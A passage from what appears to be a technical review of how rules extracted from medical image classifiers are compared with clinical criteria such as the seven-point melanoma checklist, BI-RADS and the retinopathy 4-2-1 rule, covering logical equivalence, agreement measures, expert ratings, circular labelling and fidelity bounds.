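- prominent intraretinal microvascular abnormalities, or IRMA (abnormal small vessels within the retina), in at least 1 quadrant.

Neither a concept such as "haemorrhages present" nor the total number of haemorrhages can express the first condition. An eye with 21 haemorrhages in every quadrant meets the condition with a total of 84, while an eye with 30 in each of three quadrants and none in the fourth has 90 and does not. Software must find each haemorrhage, assign it to a quadrant and count. If it misses one haemorrhage in a quadrant that has 21, it will wrongly find that the eye does not meet the condition. A photograph of only the central retina may not show enough of each quadrant to apply the rule.

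The rule can still be written as logic with 12 concepts, one for each sign in each quadrant. It then has 11 alternatives: one for haemorrhages, six for the possible pairs of quadrants with beading, and four for IRMA. Each alternative also requires the absence of proliferative signs. When those signs are absent, 4,021 of the 4,096 possible combinations of the 12 concepts count as severe, so a rule that always outputs "severe" would match 98% of that truth table.

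### BI-RADS as a vocabulary

BI-RADS provides terms for describing breast lesions and a set of risk categories, such as 4A for a cancer risk above 2% and up to 10%. It has no points table that converts margin, shape and other findings into a category, so the radiologist judges which category applies.

*Reading the Mask* (Sharma, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) arranges the BI-RADS terms for breast MRI as a decision tree with 14 entries. Its program fills in eight from the scan and an outline of the tumour. The other six stay empty, including the final risk category, which requires the patient's history and earlier scans.

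Even the eight entries needed thresholds that BI-RADS mostly does not provide. It does define a lesion smaller than 5 mm as a "focus" and not a mass. Sharma and colleagues set the cut-off for the roundness of a mass so that a third of the lesions in their collection fall below it. All 1,506 cases in the collection are cancers, so the program classifies a tumour as irregular by comparison with other cancers, not by a clinical standard.

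For the margin, the program uses the ratio of surface area to volume, which is higher for a jagged outline but, as the paper notes, also depends on size. A smooth sphere with a radius of 5 mm has a ratio of 0.6 per millimetre, and one with a radius of 15 mm has a ratio of 0.2. The program could therefore describe the smaller sphere's margin as more irregular when both are equally smooth.

A researcher could avoid these choices by learning rules from the categories that radiologists assigned to past cases. Those rules would describe the radiologists' habits, so a network could break them without violating BI-RADS.

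### History and wording

A second seven-point checklist for melanoma has the same logical form. Doctors use it without a dermatoscope, and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends it for primary care, according to *A systematic review of the frequency of features of the seven‐point checklist* (Congdon and Davis, 2023). The version in *Melanoma Skin Cancer* (2025) gives 2 points each for a change in size, shape or colour, and 1 point each for a diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, crusting or bleeding, and itch or another change in sensation. The threshold is again 3, so this checklist also has 19 alternatives.

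A single image cannot show that a mole has grown or that it itches, so a classifier that receives only the image can at best reproduce part of this checklist. Because both lists have versions called the "revised seven-point checklist", a researcher could easily test a network against the wrong one.

The terms for the findings have also changed. The 1998 version of the dermoscopic checklist called one of its major criteria "gray-blue areas". *7-Point Checklist*, a page from an online tutorial by dermoscopy experts, lists "gray-blue areas" under regression structures, a minor criterion. A lesion with gray-blue areas and irregular streaks therefore scores 3 under the 1998 version and 2 under the tutorial's version.

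Summaries introduce further errors. Venturi and colleagues say the checklist has four minor criteria but name only three, omitting streaks, although they report streaks in their results. Translating their description literally would give 13 alternatives instead of 19.

### Readers who disagree

Words such as "atypical" and "irregular" leave room for judgement, and dermatologists often disagree about whether a finding is present. Two studies measured agreement between readers on scales where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers* (Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues, 2022), five dermatologists assessed 200 images. *Validity and Reliability of Dermoscopic Criteria Used to Differentiate Nevi From Melanoma* (Carrera, Marchetti and colleagues, 2016) used assessments of 477 lesions from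 130 readers, most of whom regularly used dermoscopy.

| Finding | Five readers | 130 readers |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Irregular or atypical vessels | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Regression | 0.47 | 0.11 |

The statistics differ slightly between the studies, and the smaller group may have agreed more because its members came from only two hospitals. Either way, agreement is low. Suppose two readers each see a veil in 30% of lesions. They would agree on 58% by chance, and a score of 0.35 means they agree on about 73%. When the first reader sees a veil, the second also sees one only 55% of the time.

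For a lesion with only a veil and streaks, missing either finding changes the checklist result, so the result of applying the criteria to that image depends on who marked the findings. Carrera and colleagues dealt with this by counting a finding as present if at least half of a lesion's readers saw it.

Readers can agree more on the final result than on the individual findings. In *Dermoscopy of pigmented skin lesions* (2003), 40 experienced readers assessed 108 lesions. Their agreement was fair to good for whole diagnostic methods, including the seven-point checklist, but poor for most individual findings. One likely reason is that a lesion with many findings stays above the threshold even when a reader misses one.

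Many dermatologists do not work from a checklist. Half of the 130 readers in Carrera and colleagues' study preferred pattern analysis, which has no fixed formula, and only 13 preferred the seven-point checklist. A network that departs from the checklist may still be close to what many specialists do.

### Criteria that accept false alarms

A 2011 revision of the dermoscopic checklist lowered the threshold from 3 points to 1. Any single finding is then enough, so the point values no longer matter and the 19 alternatives reduce to "A or B or V or S or P or D or R". Under this rule, 127 of the 128 possible combinations of findings are positive.

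The revision came from a test in which eight dermatologists assessed 300 lesions: 100 melanomas, 100 benign moles that doctors had removed, and 100 moles that doctors were only monitoring. The table shows how often each threshold led to a recommendation to remove the lesion.

| Lesions | Threshold 3 | Threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | 77.9% | 87.8% |
| Benign moles that doctors had removed | 60.3% | 72.0% |
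| Moles that doctors were monitoring | 14.4% | 25.5% |

Venturi and colleagues give the revised checklist's sensitivity as 87.8% and its specificity as 74.5%, though the specificity applies only to the monitored moles. Among the moles that had looked suspicious enough to remove, 28% would not have been removed under the revised checklist.

The checklist produces so many false alarms because it helps a doctor decide whether to remove a lesion, and missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. A network trained on biopsy results instead predicts whether the lesion is a melanoma. If it classified all 300 lesions correctly, it would agree with the original checklist on about 68% of them and with the revised one on about 63%. Before measuring criteria agreement, researchers therefore need to specify which version they use and whether it is meant for the same task as the network.

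Venturi and colleagues regard their results as further validation of the revised checklist because all 60 melanomas had at least one of the seven findings. However, their sample contained no benign lesions, so a rule to remove every lesion would also have caught all 60 melanomas.

### Automatic translation

Translating guidelines by hand is slow, and language models can now do much of the work. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to turn NICE guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into rules that a program can run. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then defined relations such as "has a symptom" or "offer a scan", and then wrote the rules. One rule is to consider an urgent CT scan if a patient is at least 60, has lost weight and has at least one of seven other problems,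 such as back pain or new diabetes. In disjunctive normal form, that rule has seven alternatives, one for each of these problems.

The method produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and judged most of them correct. The most common error was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". This error is hard to notice because the rule still runs and looks sensible.

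Gupta and colleagues then applied the pancreatic rules to 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The resulting recommendations had an F1 score of 82.5% when compared with those clinicians derived from the guideline. A language model also extracted the facts from each description, so this score combines errors in the rules with errors in reading the cases.

The examples in the model's instructions came from the pancreatic guideline, and the translation was less accurate for lung cancer. The three-step method did no better there than asking for the rules in a single step, although it left fewer recommendations untranslated.

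The NICE rules mostly concern which test or treatment to offer next. To use them with an image classifier, someone would still have to link each term in the rules to a concept that software can detect. Writing the rules as logic also does not resolve vague wording or disagreement between readers.

### Criteria built into a classifier

Researchers can also build the criteria into the classifier instead of comparing them with a finished network. They often fix only the list of findings and let training determine how the findings combine. Wang and colleagues' network, for example, predicts the seven checklist findings from two photographs of a lesion and replaces the checklist's 2 and 1 points with learned weights. Even a small change in a weight can stop a finding from influencing the result. If the threshold stays at 3 and only the weight of regression changes, from 1 to 0.9, regression can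 no longer affect any result, because the other findings always add up to a whole number.

*Single Domain Generalization in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Urooj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) takes the signs of retinopathy from clinical guidelines, including more than 20 haemorrhages in every quadrant. Its system, KG-DG, detects lesions and measures blood vessels, then passes the results to a classifier trained on graded images. The classifier learns how to combine the signs from those images and does not have to follow the 4-2-1 rule. A separate network grades the same image from its pixels. In the simplest version, the system outputs the grade from whichever of the two is more confident, so some grades do not depend on the clinical signs.

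A related system, *NEURO-GUARD* (Urooj, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), uses a language model to retrieve medical literature, summarise it as rules and write code to detect the relevant signs. When experts' outlines of the lesions were available for tuning the detectors, the best classifier based on these signs reached 84.7% accuracy on APTOS, a public collection of retinal photographs. Without the outlines, the best result was 73.8%.

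In the version without outlines, the tuning procedure favors settings that detect about as many lesions as clinicians would expect. Any match between the detected lesions and clinical expectations is therefore partly a result of the tuning.

If a network's design guarantees that its output agrees with a clinical rule, that agreement is not evidence of what the network has learned. Suppose a developer fixes a network's last step to the seven-point formula, which adds up the points for seven predicted findings. For every image, the output then matches the result of applying the checklist to those predicted findings, even before training. It would still match if the network had learned to report a veil whenever the photograph contained a ruler. Only a comparison with findings marked by dermatologists could reveal that mistake, because it would test how well the network detects findings.

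The same problem affects written explanations. Sharma and colleagues had a language model turn their BI-RADS entries into sentences, which reproduced 99.98% of the entries correctly. The model was given only those entries and an instruction to describe them, and a fixed template did equally well. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not show that the entries are clinically correct. The sentences also do not explain how the software that outlined the tumour found it.

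The parts of a design that training is free to change can still provide evidence. If Wang and colleagues' network learned a very low weight for regression, that would be evidence about the network and its training images. Its use of the seven checklist findings is not such evidence, because its designers required it.

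## Comparing extracted rules with the criteria

When the extracted rules and the diagnostic criteria are both formulas over the same concepts, the strictest comparison requires them to give the same answer for every possible combination of findings. Looser comparisons require only that they agree on most real images, that they use the same findings, or that a doctor thinks the rules make sense. The studies described below mostly used the looser comparisons.

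### Equivalence and implication

In the example with 1,000 skin images, the extracted rules classify an image as melanoma if it shows a blue-white veil (B), or if it shows both an atypical pigment network (A) and irregular streaks (S). The seven-point checklist, limited to these three findings, requires at least two of them.

| Concepts present | Images | Rule set | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 500 | not | not |
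| A | 120 | not | not |
| B | 60 | melanoma | not |
| S | 100 | not | not |
| A and B | 80 | melanoma | melanoma |
| A and S | 70 | melanoma | melanoma |
| B and S | 30 | melanoma | melanoma |
| A, B and S | 40 | melanoma | melanoma |

Two formulas are *logically equivalent* if they give the same answer in every row. These two are not, because they differ on lesions with only a veil. Equivalent formulas can be written differently. For example, "(A or B) and (B or S)" gives the same eight answers as "B or (A and S)".

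The test has only two outcomes, so one differing row gives the same result as eight. It also counts rows for impossible combinations, such as a pigment network that is both typical and atypical, unless someone excludes them first. It compares only the formulas and does not measure how well the software detects the findings in them.

One formula *implies* another if every combination that is positive under the first is also positive under the second. Here the checklist implies the rule set but not the reverse, so the rules flag every lesion that the checklist flags, and some others. Knowing the direction is more informative than knowing only that the two are not equivalent, because missing a melanoma is worse than a false alarm. But implication in this direction is easy to achieve, since the checklist also implies a rule that labels every lesion a melanoma.

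Both tests need a shared vocabulary. If one formula contains "irregular streaks" and the other "atypical streaks", a program will treat them as separate findings. *Radiology Guideline-derived Decision Graph for Efficient Clinical Decision Support* addresses this with a list of terms, aliases and definitions, and merges two entries only if they have the same clinical meaning and the same criteria. Each of its rules has a starting condition, such as an earlier conclusion about the patient. A guideline in this form doesn't cover patients who meet none of the starting conditions, so a comparison has to leave them out.

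### Searching for a counterexample

When there are too many concepts to check every row, a program called a SAT solver can search for a combination on which two formulas differ, ruling out large groups of combinations at once. In the example, it would return "veil present, atypical network and streaks absent". A dermatologist can then decide whether that difference matters. The formulas are equivalent if the search finishes without finding such a combination, but if it runs out of time, we don't know whether they are.

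Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studies the same kind of search, for inputs where a rule and the network itself disagree. A rule holds only if it is true of every possible input, so one failing input refutes it. Wurm proves that the problem is co-NP-complete for a common type of network. This means that a counterexample is quick to verify once found, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. Wurm also considers whether a rule set is consistent (its rules never contradict each other) and exhaustive (every input gets an answer). Both are worth checking before comparing the rules with clinical criteria, because a rule set that gives two diagnoses for one lesion has no single answer to compare.

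For an image network, "every possible input" includes random noise and other grids of numbers that no camera would produce. Most clinical rules would probably fail on some of these, so a counterexample is useful only if it resembles a real image. Wurm's rules also place conditions directly on the input numbers, so to test a rule about a veil this way, researchers would have to include the concept predictor in the network under test.

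Researchers can also check whether extracted rules violate a single property of the criteria, such as monotonicity. The checklist is monotone because findings only add points, so an additional finding can never change the result from "melanoma" to "not melanoma". *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) includes a chart of diagnostic rules that marks violations of monotonicity in red. This test catches rules in which a warning sign counts against the diagnosis, but it would miss the difference between the two formulas in the melanoma example, because both are monotone.

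### Agreement on real images

Criteria agreement weights each combination by how often it occurs. The rule set and the checklist differ only on the 60 images with a veil alone, so they agree on 940 of 1,000 images, or 94%. A rule that always predicts "not melanoma" would agree with the checklist on 78%. The rule set scores 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The 94% agreement depends on how often each combination of findings occurs in the test images. At a clinic where a fifth of the lesions had only a veil, the same two formulas would agree on 80% of lesions. The percentage also doesn't show which lesions the formulas disagree about. Another rule set might match the checklist except on the 40 images with all three findings, which it classifies as "not melanoma". Its criteria agreement would be higher, at 96%, even though it missed the most suspicious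 lesions. Combinations that never occur in the test images don't affect the percentage.

Perfect agreement may also be too much to expect from a short list of findings. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* describes an earlier study that obtained diagnostic rules from an expert and compared them with a radiologist's diagnoses. The two matched in 18 of 30 cases. The other 12 depended on features that were not among the 11 on the study's list.

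### Overlap of the concepts named

A simpler comparison divides the number of concepts the two formulas share by the number that appear in either. The rule set and the checklist both use A, B and S, so their overlap is 3 out of 3, or 100%, even though they disagree on 60 images. Checking the direction of each concept would not reveal this disagreement, since all three count towards melanoma in both formulas. The overlap would also be 100% for the rule "melanoma if fewer than two of A, B and S", which contradicts the checklist on every image, although checking directions would reveal that contradiction.

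The overlap measure can also be too low. The rule "B, or B and regression" always gives the same result as "B", but its overlap with "B" is only 50% because it includes regression, which never affects the result.

Some papers compare only one concept. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) extracts formulas from networks trained on tables of data, including heart-disease records. One training run produced a very small network that relied on the number of major heart vessels visible in an imaging test. The paper treats this as validation because that variable is known to be the strongest predictor in those records. The result shows that the method kept an important variable in that run, but not that the formula uses the right threshold or combines the variable correctly with others. The evidence that this variable is the strongest predictor also comes partly from the same records.

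### Blind ratings by dermatology experts

When criteria have no exact formula, researchers often ask experts to judge the rules, or explanations derived from the rules. *NeRD* (June 2026) includes such a test. It first uses LogicCBM, which combines concepts in pairs, to learn logical rules from annotated findings and diagnoses. For each training image, it keeps the rules for the correct diagnosis whose conditions hold, removes duplicates, and writes the remaining findings into a template. A vision-language model then learns to produce similar explanations for new images.

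The main competitor, *WISE* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), was an earlier method that used decision trees to select the findings that best separate an image's diagnosis from the others. *NeRD* argues that this can favour findings that predict the diagnosis but play no part in clinical criteria. NeRD could have the same problem, because its rules also come from data and not from a guideline.

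The experts had training in dermatology. Three rated explanations for Derm7pt, a collection of dermoscopic images, and two rated explanations for the skin photographs in Fitzpatrick17k. Each expert received four versions of the text, in random order, for each of eight training images. From the text alone, they chose one of five answers, from "very likely benign" to "very likely malignant" (or the equivalent for melanoma). A confident correct answer scored 2, a less confident one 1, and "uncertain" 0. Wrong answers scored −1 or −2.

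| Text | Derm7pt, mean of 24 ratings | Fitzpatrick17k, mean of 16 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| NeRD | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| NeRD with one or two findings removed at random | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| WISE | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| All annotated findings | 0.67 | 0.81 |

NeRD had the highest mean on both collections, but there were few ratings. On Derm7pt, it led WISE by eight points in total, and changing two of WISE's ratings from "confident and wrong" to "confident and right" would erase that lead. On Fitzpatrick17k, it led the full list of findings by two points.

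The score measures whether the text led an expert to the reference diagnosis. The paper describes the result as evidence of clinical plausibility, but a text can lead to the right diagnosis without following any guideline. NeRD and WISE both select findings with the correct diagnosis already known, so their texts, unlike the full list, can omit findings that point to a different diagnosis. The annotations in Derm7pt cover the seven findings of the dermoscopic checklist, so the paper could have run a stricter test by comparing its rules directly with the checklist formula.

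The rules came from annotations and diagnoses, and the experts rated texts built from those annotations, not the explanations that the trained model wrote for new images. The ratings are therefore also not evidence about a trained classifier.

Both papers define "interpretability" as the share of statements about findings that match the experts' annotations. On Derm7pt, NeRD scored 76.8% and WISE 57.1%. On Fitzpatrick17k, they scored 94.1% and 85.9%, but the average image there has only three of the 32 findings, so calling every finding absent would be correct about 91% of the time. The measure tests whether an explanation describes the image correctly, but not the step from the findings to the diagnosis.

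*NeRD* reports a correction test on the 73 Derm7pt test images that the trained model had misdiagnosed and for which it had predicted at least one wrong finding. The researchers replaced the wrong findings with the annotated ones, 2.26 per image on average, and had the model diagnose the images again. This corrected 20 diagnoses and left 53 wrong, raising accuracy on the whole test set of 395 images from 80.76% to 85.82%. The test left out images that the model had diagnosed correctly, so accuracy could not fall. In practice, a doctor would not know in advance which diagnoses were wrong, and correcting a finding might make a correct diagnosis wrong.

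Sometimes no rule over the available findings can distinguish one disease from another. Jiang and colleagues found that some skin diseases have identical patterns of SkinCon concepts, so a rule for one of these diseases would apply equally to another, even if experts found it entirely convincing.

### Guideline scores for explanations in MedCBR

In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) had a radiologist score explanations against a guideline. Their system, MedCBR, diagnoses breast cancer from ultrasound images and mammograms. It computes the diagnosis and the concepts separately, both from the same image features. A language model then receives both, together with a text based on BI-RADS, and writes an explanation.

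The instruction to the language model begins "Assuming the diagnosis is correct", so the model justifies a diagnosis that another part of the system has already made. Its explanation doesn't influence the diagnosis, and the concepts it cites may not have influenced it either. The researchers also tested a version in which the diagnosis had to be made from the concepts. On ultrasound images, that version had an AUC of 92.0%, compared with 94.2% for MedCBR. MedCBR was therefore more accurate, but its concepts are weaker evidence of how it reached the diagnosis.

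One radiologist trained in breast imaging scored the explanations for 20 cases without knowing the biopsy results. The scores measured whether each explanation interpreted the concepts correctly, combined them coherently, and assigned a suitable BI-RADS category. The table shows the ultrasound results for MedCBR and for two existing models that received the image and the guideline.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Interpretation | Combination | Category |
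|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 30.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| MedGemma-4B | 35.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| MedCBR | 82.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 86% |

Qwen2.5VL-7B recognised no benign lesions, yet its explanations received almost perfect guideline scores. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that such models mention whichever concepts give the simplest explanation, even if the image doesn't support them. MedCBR, which had to use concepts predicted from the image, some of them conflicting, scored lower. An explanation can apply a guideline correctly to findings that aren't in the image, so an expert would have to compare the stated findings with the image as well as with the guideline to detect this.

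The language model did not always follow the instruction to assume that the diagnosis was correct. When Harmanani and colleagues tested the system on bird photographs, the model rejected one wrong species because too many predicted features conflicted with the field guide. In a mammography case, however, it generated a justification for a wrong diagnosis of cancer, which stated that the lesion's regular shape did not offset the risk.

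### Removing descriptors and retraining

Zhong and colleagues (October 2026) compared a system with BI-RADS by retraining it without particular groups of descriptors, and found that the margin descriptors mattered most to its accuracy. On the 6,741 test patients, from 14 collections, removing any group significantly reduced sensitivity, but only removing the margin group significantly changed specificity.

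Zhong and colleagues note that this fits the established importance of the margin in assessing breast lesions. The comparison refines concept overlap by ranking the findings instead of only listing them. It still does not show which margins count as suspicious or how the system combines them with other findings. BI-RADS has no formula for combining findings, so there was no exact rule to test.

In addition, radiologists supply the descriptors in this system as inputs; the network does not find them in the image. The experiment therefore shows that a radiologist's description of the margin improves the diagnosis. A network that receives only the image might classify margins differently or not use them.

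To examine single cases, Zhong and colleagues removed one descriptor at a time. In a malignant lesion, removing "indistinct" lowered the predicted probability of cancer by 0.744. In a benign lesion, removing "hypoechoic" (darker than the surrounding tissue) raised that probability by 0.333. The researchers chose these two lesions as illustrations.

The study also shows that a radiologist's grade can be an unstable standard for comparison. When eight radiologists independently graded 300 cases, their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.234 on the BI-RADS grade and 0.517 on whether a lesion was malignant. A rule set that perfectly matched one radiologist's grades would often disagree with another's.

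### "Consistent with clinical knowledge"

Papers often use a few examples to support a claim that their rules make clinical sense. Gao and colleagues, for instance, describe their rules as "aligning with established clinical knowledge" on the basis of three skin findings. *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis* (2024) uses two images to show that its explanations are plausible, one of a skin lesion and one from a collection of lung scans. Both were chosen from images that the full model diagnosed correctly and a reduced version did not.

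Even a model that assigns labels at random can easily produce a few rules that match clinical criteria. If a network labelled each of 20 findings "malignant" or "benign" by coin toss, about ten labels would match the textbook, and the chance of getting at least three matches to show as examples would be over 99.9%. Such examples are informative only if the reader knows how many rules there were and how the examples were chosen. A better test would have clinicians score every rule, or a random sample, mixed with rules whose conclusions had been reversed. If they accepted the reversed rules nearly as often as the real ones, their approval of the real ones would mean little.

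The systematic review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) also notes that inspecting examples cannot distinguish explanations that are merely plausible from ones that correctly describe the model. According to work cited in the review, checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests only the model's accuracy. An accurate network will tend to give diagnoses that have a sensible-looking reason, whether or not it used that reason.

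### Circular labels

Agreement with clinical criteria is weaker evidence when the same doctors supplied both the findings and the diagnoses. A dermatologist who already believes a lesion is a melanoma may be more likely to see an atypical network in it. The annotations then contain the association that the researchers hope to discover.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 melanomas and 100 benign lesions, and each group has 20 lesions with a clear veil and 30 with a doubtful one. If readers don't know the diagnosis and mark half of the doubtful veils in each group, both groups have 35 veils, and the rule "if veil, then melanoma" is right half the time it applies. If readers know the diagnosis, they might mark all the doubtful veils in the melanomas and none in the benign lesions. The counts would then be 50 and 20, and the rule would be right 71% of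 the time. It would agree better with the textbook only because the readers used the textbook's link between veils and melanoma to decide the doubtful cases.

The problem is worse if doctors derived the diagnoses from the findings, for example by adding up checklist points. Any network that learned those diagnoses well would then agree with the checklist, so the agreement would not be evidence about the disease.

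The WISE software can introduce the same circularity when a collection has no annotated findings. It calculates a score for each concept, multiplies it by the concept's weight for the image's known diagnosis, and marks the concept as present if the result is positive. If all the scores are positive, every image with the same diagnosis gets the same findings, whatever the image shows. The skin collection that Jiang and colleagues used had expert annotations, so this step did not affect those results.

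The comparison can also be circular if the clinical knowledge comes from the same source as the training annotations. Gao and colleagues claim that their blood-cell rules are consistent with clinical observations, but the only paper they cite for this also supplied the concept annotations for training. Rules learned from those annotations were almost certain to resemble them. A haematology textbook would have been a more independent standard.

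Zhong and colleagues largely avoided the risk that radiologists would adjust a descriptor, such as a doubtful margin, to match a known result. The radiologists who annotated the descriptors for the public collections did not know whether a lesion was benign or malignant, and the final labels came from pathology. The radiologists could still form their own suspicion from the image.

### Why plausible rules can displace faithful ones

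An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people or fits what they already know, and *faithful* if it reflects how the network reaches its output. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights this information would be faithful but implausible, and a hospital would need to know what it shows.

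In the melanoma example, dermatologists choosing between the descriptions "melanoma if B, or if A and S" and "melanoma if at least two of A, B and S" would probably prefer the second, which is the checklist. But the first describes the network more accurately, agreeing with it on 916 images compared with 886 for the second. The difference comes entirely from lesions with only a veil, of which the network classifies 45 out of 60 as melanoma. Choosing the familiar rule would hide the one place where the network clearly departs from the checklist.

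Several common practices encourage this choice. Raters usually see only the rules and not the network's outputs, so they cannot reward faithfulness. Researchers may also let a clinician replace odd conditions, as happened with the collarbone filters in the chest X-ray study, and then present the edited rules as what the network learned. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the prior knowledge used in such comparisons is independent of the model. A metric based on it will therefore penalise a faithful description of a model that works in an unexpected way.

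*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that an unfaithful but plausible explanation can deceive users about how a model behaves. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because users want to understand the decision, not be persuaded that it is correct. The reader study by Zhong and colleagues suggests that persuasion has practical effects. After seeing the system's output, the radiologists changed 237 BI-RADS grades, all in cases where they had judged its visual evidence to cover relevant regions. In 62 of these changes, they raised the grade of a benign lesion or lowered that of a malignant one.

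*Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) compared methods for explaining text classifiers and concluded that an explanation could score highly on both faithfulness and plausibility. It judged plausibility against explanations written by GPT-4, and none of its tasks involved images or extracted rules. Its conclusion is still reasonable for a network that follows the clinical criteria, since a faithful description of that network will also look familiar to a doctor. Faithfulness and plausibility conflict when the network departs from the criteria, and finding such departures is the main reason to compare extracted rules with the criteria.

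## What fidelity measures and what it leaves out

Rules can seem plausible but describe a network badly, so researchers usually report their fidelity, which is how often they give the same answer as the network. If fidelity is high, the rules are about as accurate as the network, but the two may still often disagree on a rare disease or a small group of patients. They may also reach the same answer for different reasons.

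### How fidelity limits the difference in accuracy

When there are only two possible diagnoses and the rules disagree with the network, exactly one of them is right. Let *n* be the share of images on which only the network is right, and *r* the share on which only the rules are right. Then

n + r = 1 − fidelity,

n − r = network accuracy − rule accuracy.

Neither share can be negative, so *n* − *r* lies between −(*n* + *r*) and *n* + *r*. The two accuracies therefore differ by at most 1 − fidelity. If a network is 90% accurate, a rule set with 98% fidelity to it must be between 88% and 92% accurate. With three or more diagnoses, the limit still holds, but the rules and the network can disagree and both be wrong, so the equations no longer give *n* and *r* exactly.

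For two diagnoses, adding the equations gives n = (1 − fidelity + accuracy gap) / 2. This formula shows how often the network was right when it disagreed with the rules in Ngan and colleagues' pleural effusion study, if all their figures come from the same 400 training X-rays, half of them with effusion. The network's accuracy is then 96.25% and that of the first rule set 94.5%, a gap of 1.75 points. The two disagreed on 1.8% of the images, so the network was right in nearly every disagreement. After the clinician's edit, the rules were 94.75% accurate and disagreed with the network on 3.0% of the images. The network was right in three quarters of those disagreements (2.25% of all images) and the rules in the rest (0.75%). The table gives these shares as numbers of X-rays and adds the third rule set, which used a different heart-outline filter.

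| Rule set | Disagreements | Only the network right | Only the rules right | Network's 15 errors repeated by the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 7 | 0 | 15 |
| Edited | 12 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Third | 13 | 10 | 3 | 12 |

The first rule set repeats all of the network's errors and makes seven more. The edited rules avoid three of the network's errors, which helps their accuracy but makes them slightly less useful for predicting where the network fails.

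The first and edited rule sets can disagree with each other only on images where at least one of them disagrees with the network, which is at most 1.8 + 3.0 = 4.8% of the images. Yet the first set refers to the collarbones and the edited set to the hila, so rule sets that refer to different anatomy can still give almost the same answers.

The equations also give a range for fidelity when a paper reports only accuracies. Fidelity is highest when the less accurate model repeats all the errors of the more accurate one, and lowest when the two share no errors. The fourth effusion rule set, built from filters that matched no region, was 56.25% accurate, so its unreported fidelity must be between 52.5% and 60%. Kamruzzaman's single rule for breast tumours had the same accuracy as its network, 96.28%, so its fidelity must be between 92.6% and 100%.

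### The fidelity ceiling

In the example with 1,000 skin images, no rule over the three binary concepts can beat the 91.6% fidelity of "melanoma if B, or if A and S", because the network gives different answers to images with identical concepts. In general, the highest possible fidelity is

ceiling = Σ (images with the network's most common answer for combination c) / (all images),

where the sum runs over the combinations of concepts. In the example, 84 images have the less common answer for their combination. The same count appears in Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, as the loss of a single rule: the number of cases it covers minus the number in their most common class. Their method selects rules from models that combine many decision trees.

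The ceiling separates two reasons for imperfect fidelity:

1 − fidelity = (1 − ceiling) + (ceiling − fidelity).

Part of a rule's disagreement with the network comes from describing images by only these three concepts, and the rest comes from the choice of rule, for instance from keeping it short. The one-condition rule "if veil, then melanoma" has a fidelity of 87.4%. Of its 12.6 points of disagreement, 8.4 come from the concepts and 4.2 from stopping at one condition. A longer rule using the same concepts can recover only the 4.2 points, for a maximum fidelity of 91.6%. If a fourth concept perfectly separated the 45 veil-only lesions that the network calls melanoma from the 15 that it does not, that maximum would rise to 93.1%.

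*ReasonX* (2026) has an example in which only the second kind of loss occurs. It uses a decision tree with three levels of questions to imitate a model that predicts from a table of personal data whether someone earns more than 50,000. The tree agrees with the model on 92.1% of cases. Both receive the same data, so a deep enough tree could match the model on every case, but its rules would be more complicated.

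An ordinary tree learner may also miss the best tree of a given size because it chooses one question at a time. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), programs that search for the optimal tree or rule list can be applied to surrogates by replacing the correct labels with the model's outputs. Such a search would show whether longer rules are necessary or the learner missed a better short one. The survey also distinguishes surrogates that match a model on a finite set of cases from those that must match it on every possible input. Rules over concepts cannot meet the stricter requirement if their fidelity ceiling is below 100%.

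The ceiling on fidelity becomes misleading when there are many concepts. If 1,000 images have 1,000 different combinations of 48 concepts, each combination has only one answer and the ceiling is 100%. A list of 1,000 rules, one for each image, would reach that ceiling but might do poorly on new images.

### Fidelity for each diagnosis

A single fidelity figure counts every image equally, so common diagnoses dominate it. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images show a cancer and that a rule set has 98% fidelity. It disagrees with the network on 20 images. If all 20 are cancers, the rules give a different answer on 40% of the cancers. In general, the share of disagreements within a diagnosis can be as high as

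(1 − fidelity) / (share of images with that diagnosis).

Accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. Even if the network detected all 20 of these cancers and the rules missed them, the rules would be only two percentage points less accurate.

Reporting fidelity separately for each diagnosis shows differences that the overall figure hides. Researchers can group images by the reference diagnosis or, if they have none, by the network's diagnosis. In the skin example, the rules agree with the network on 244 of the 292 images it classifies as melanoma (83.6%) and on 672 of the other 708 (94.9%). The overall fidelity of 91.6% overstates how well the rules match the network's melanoma diagnoses.

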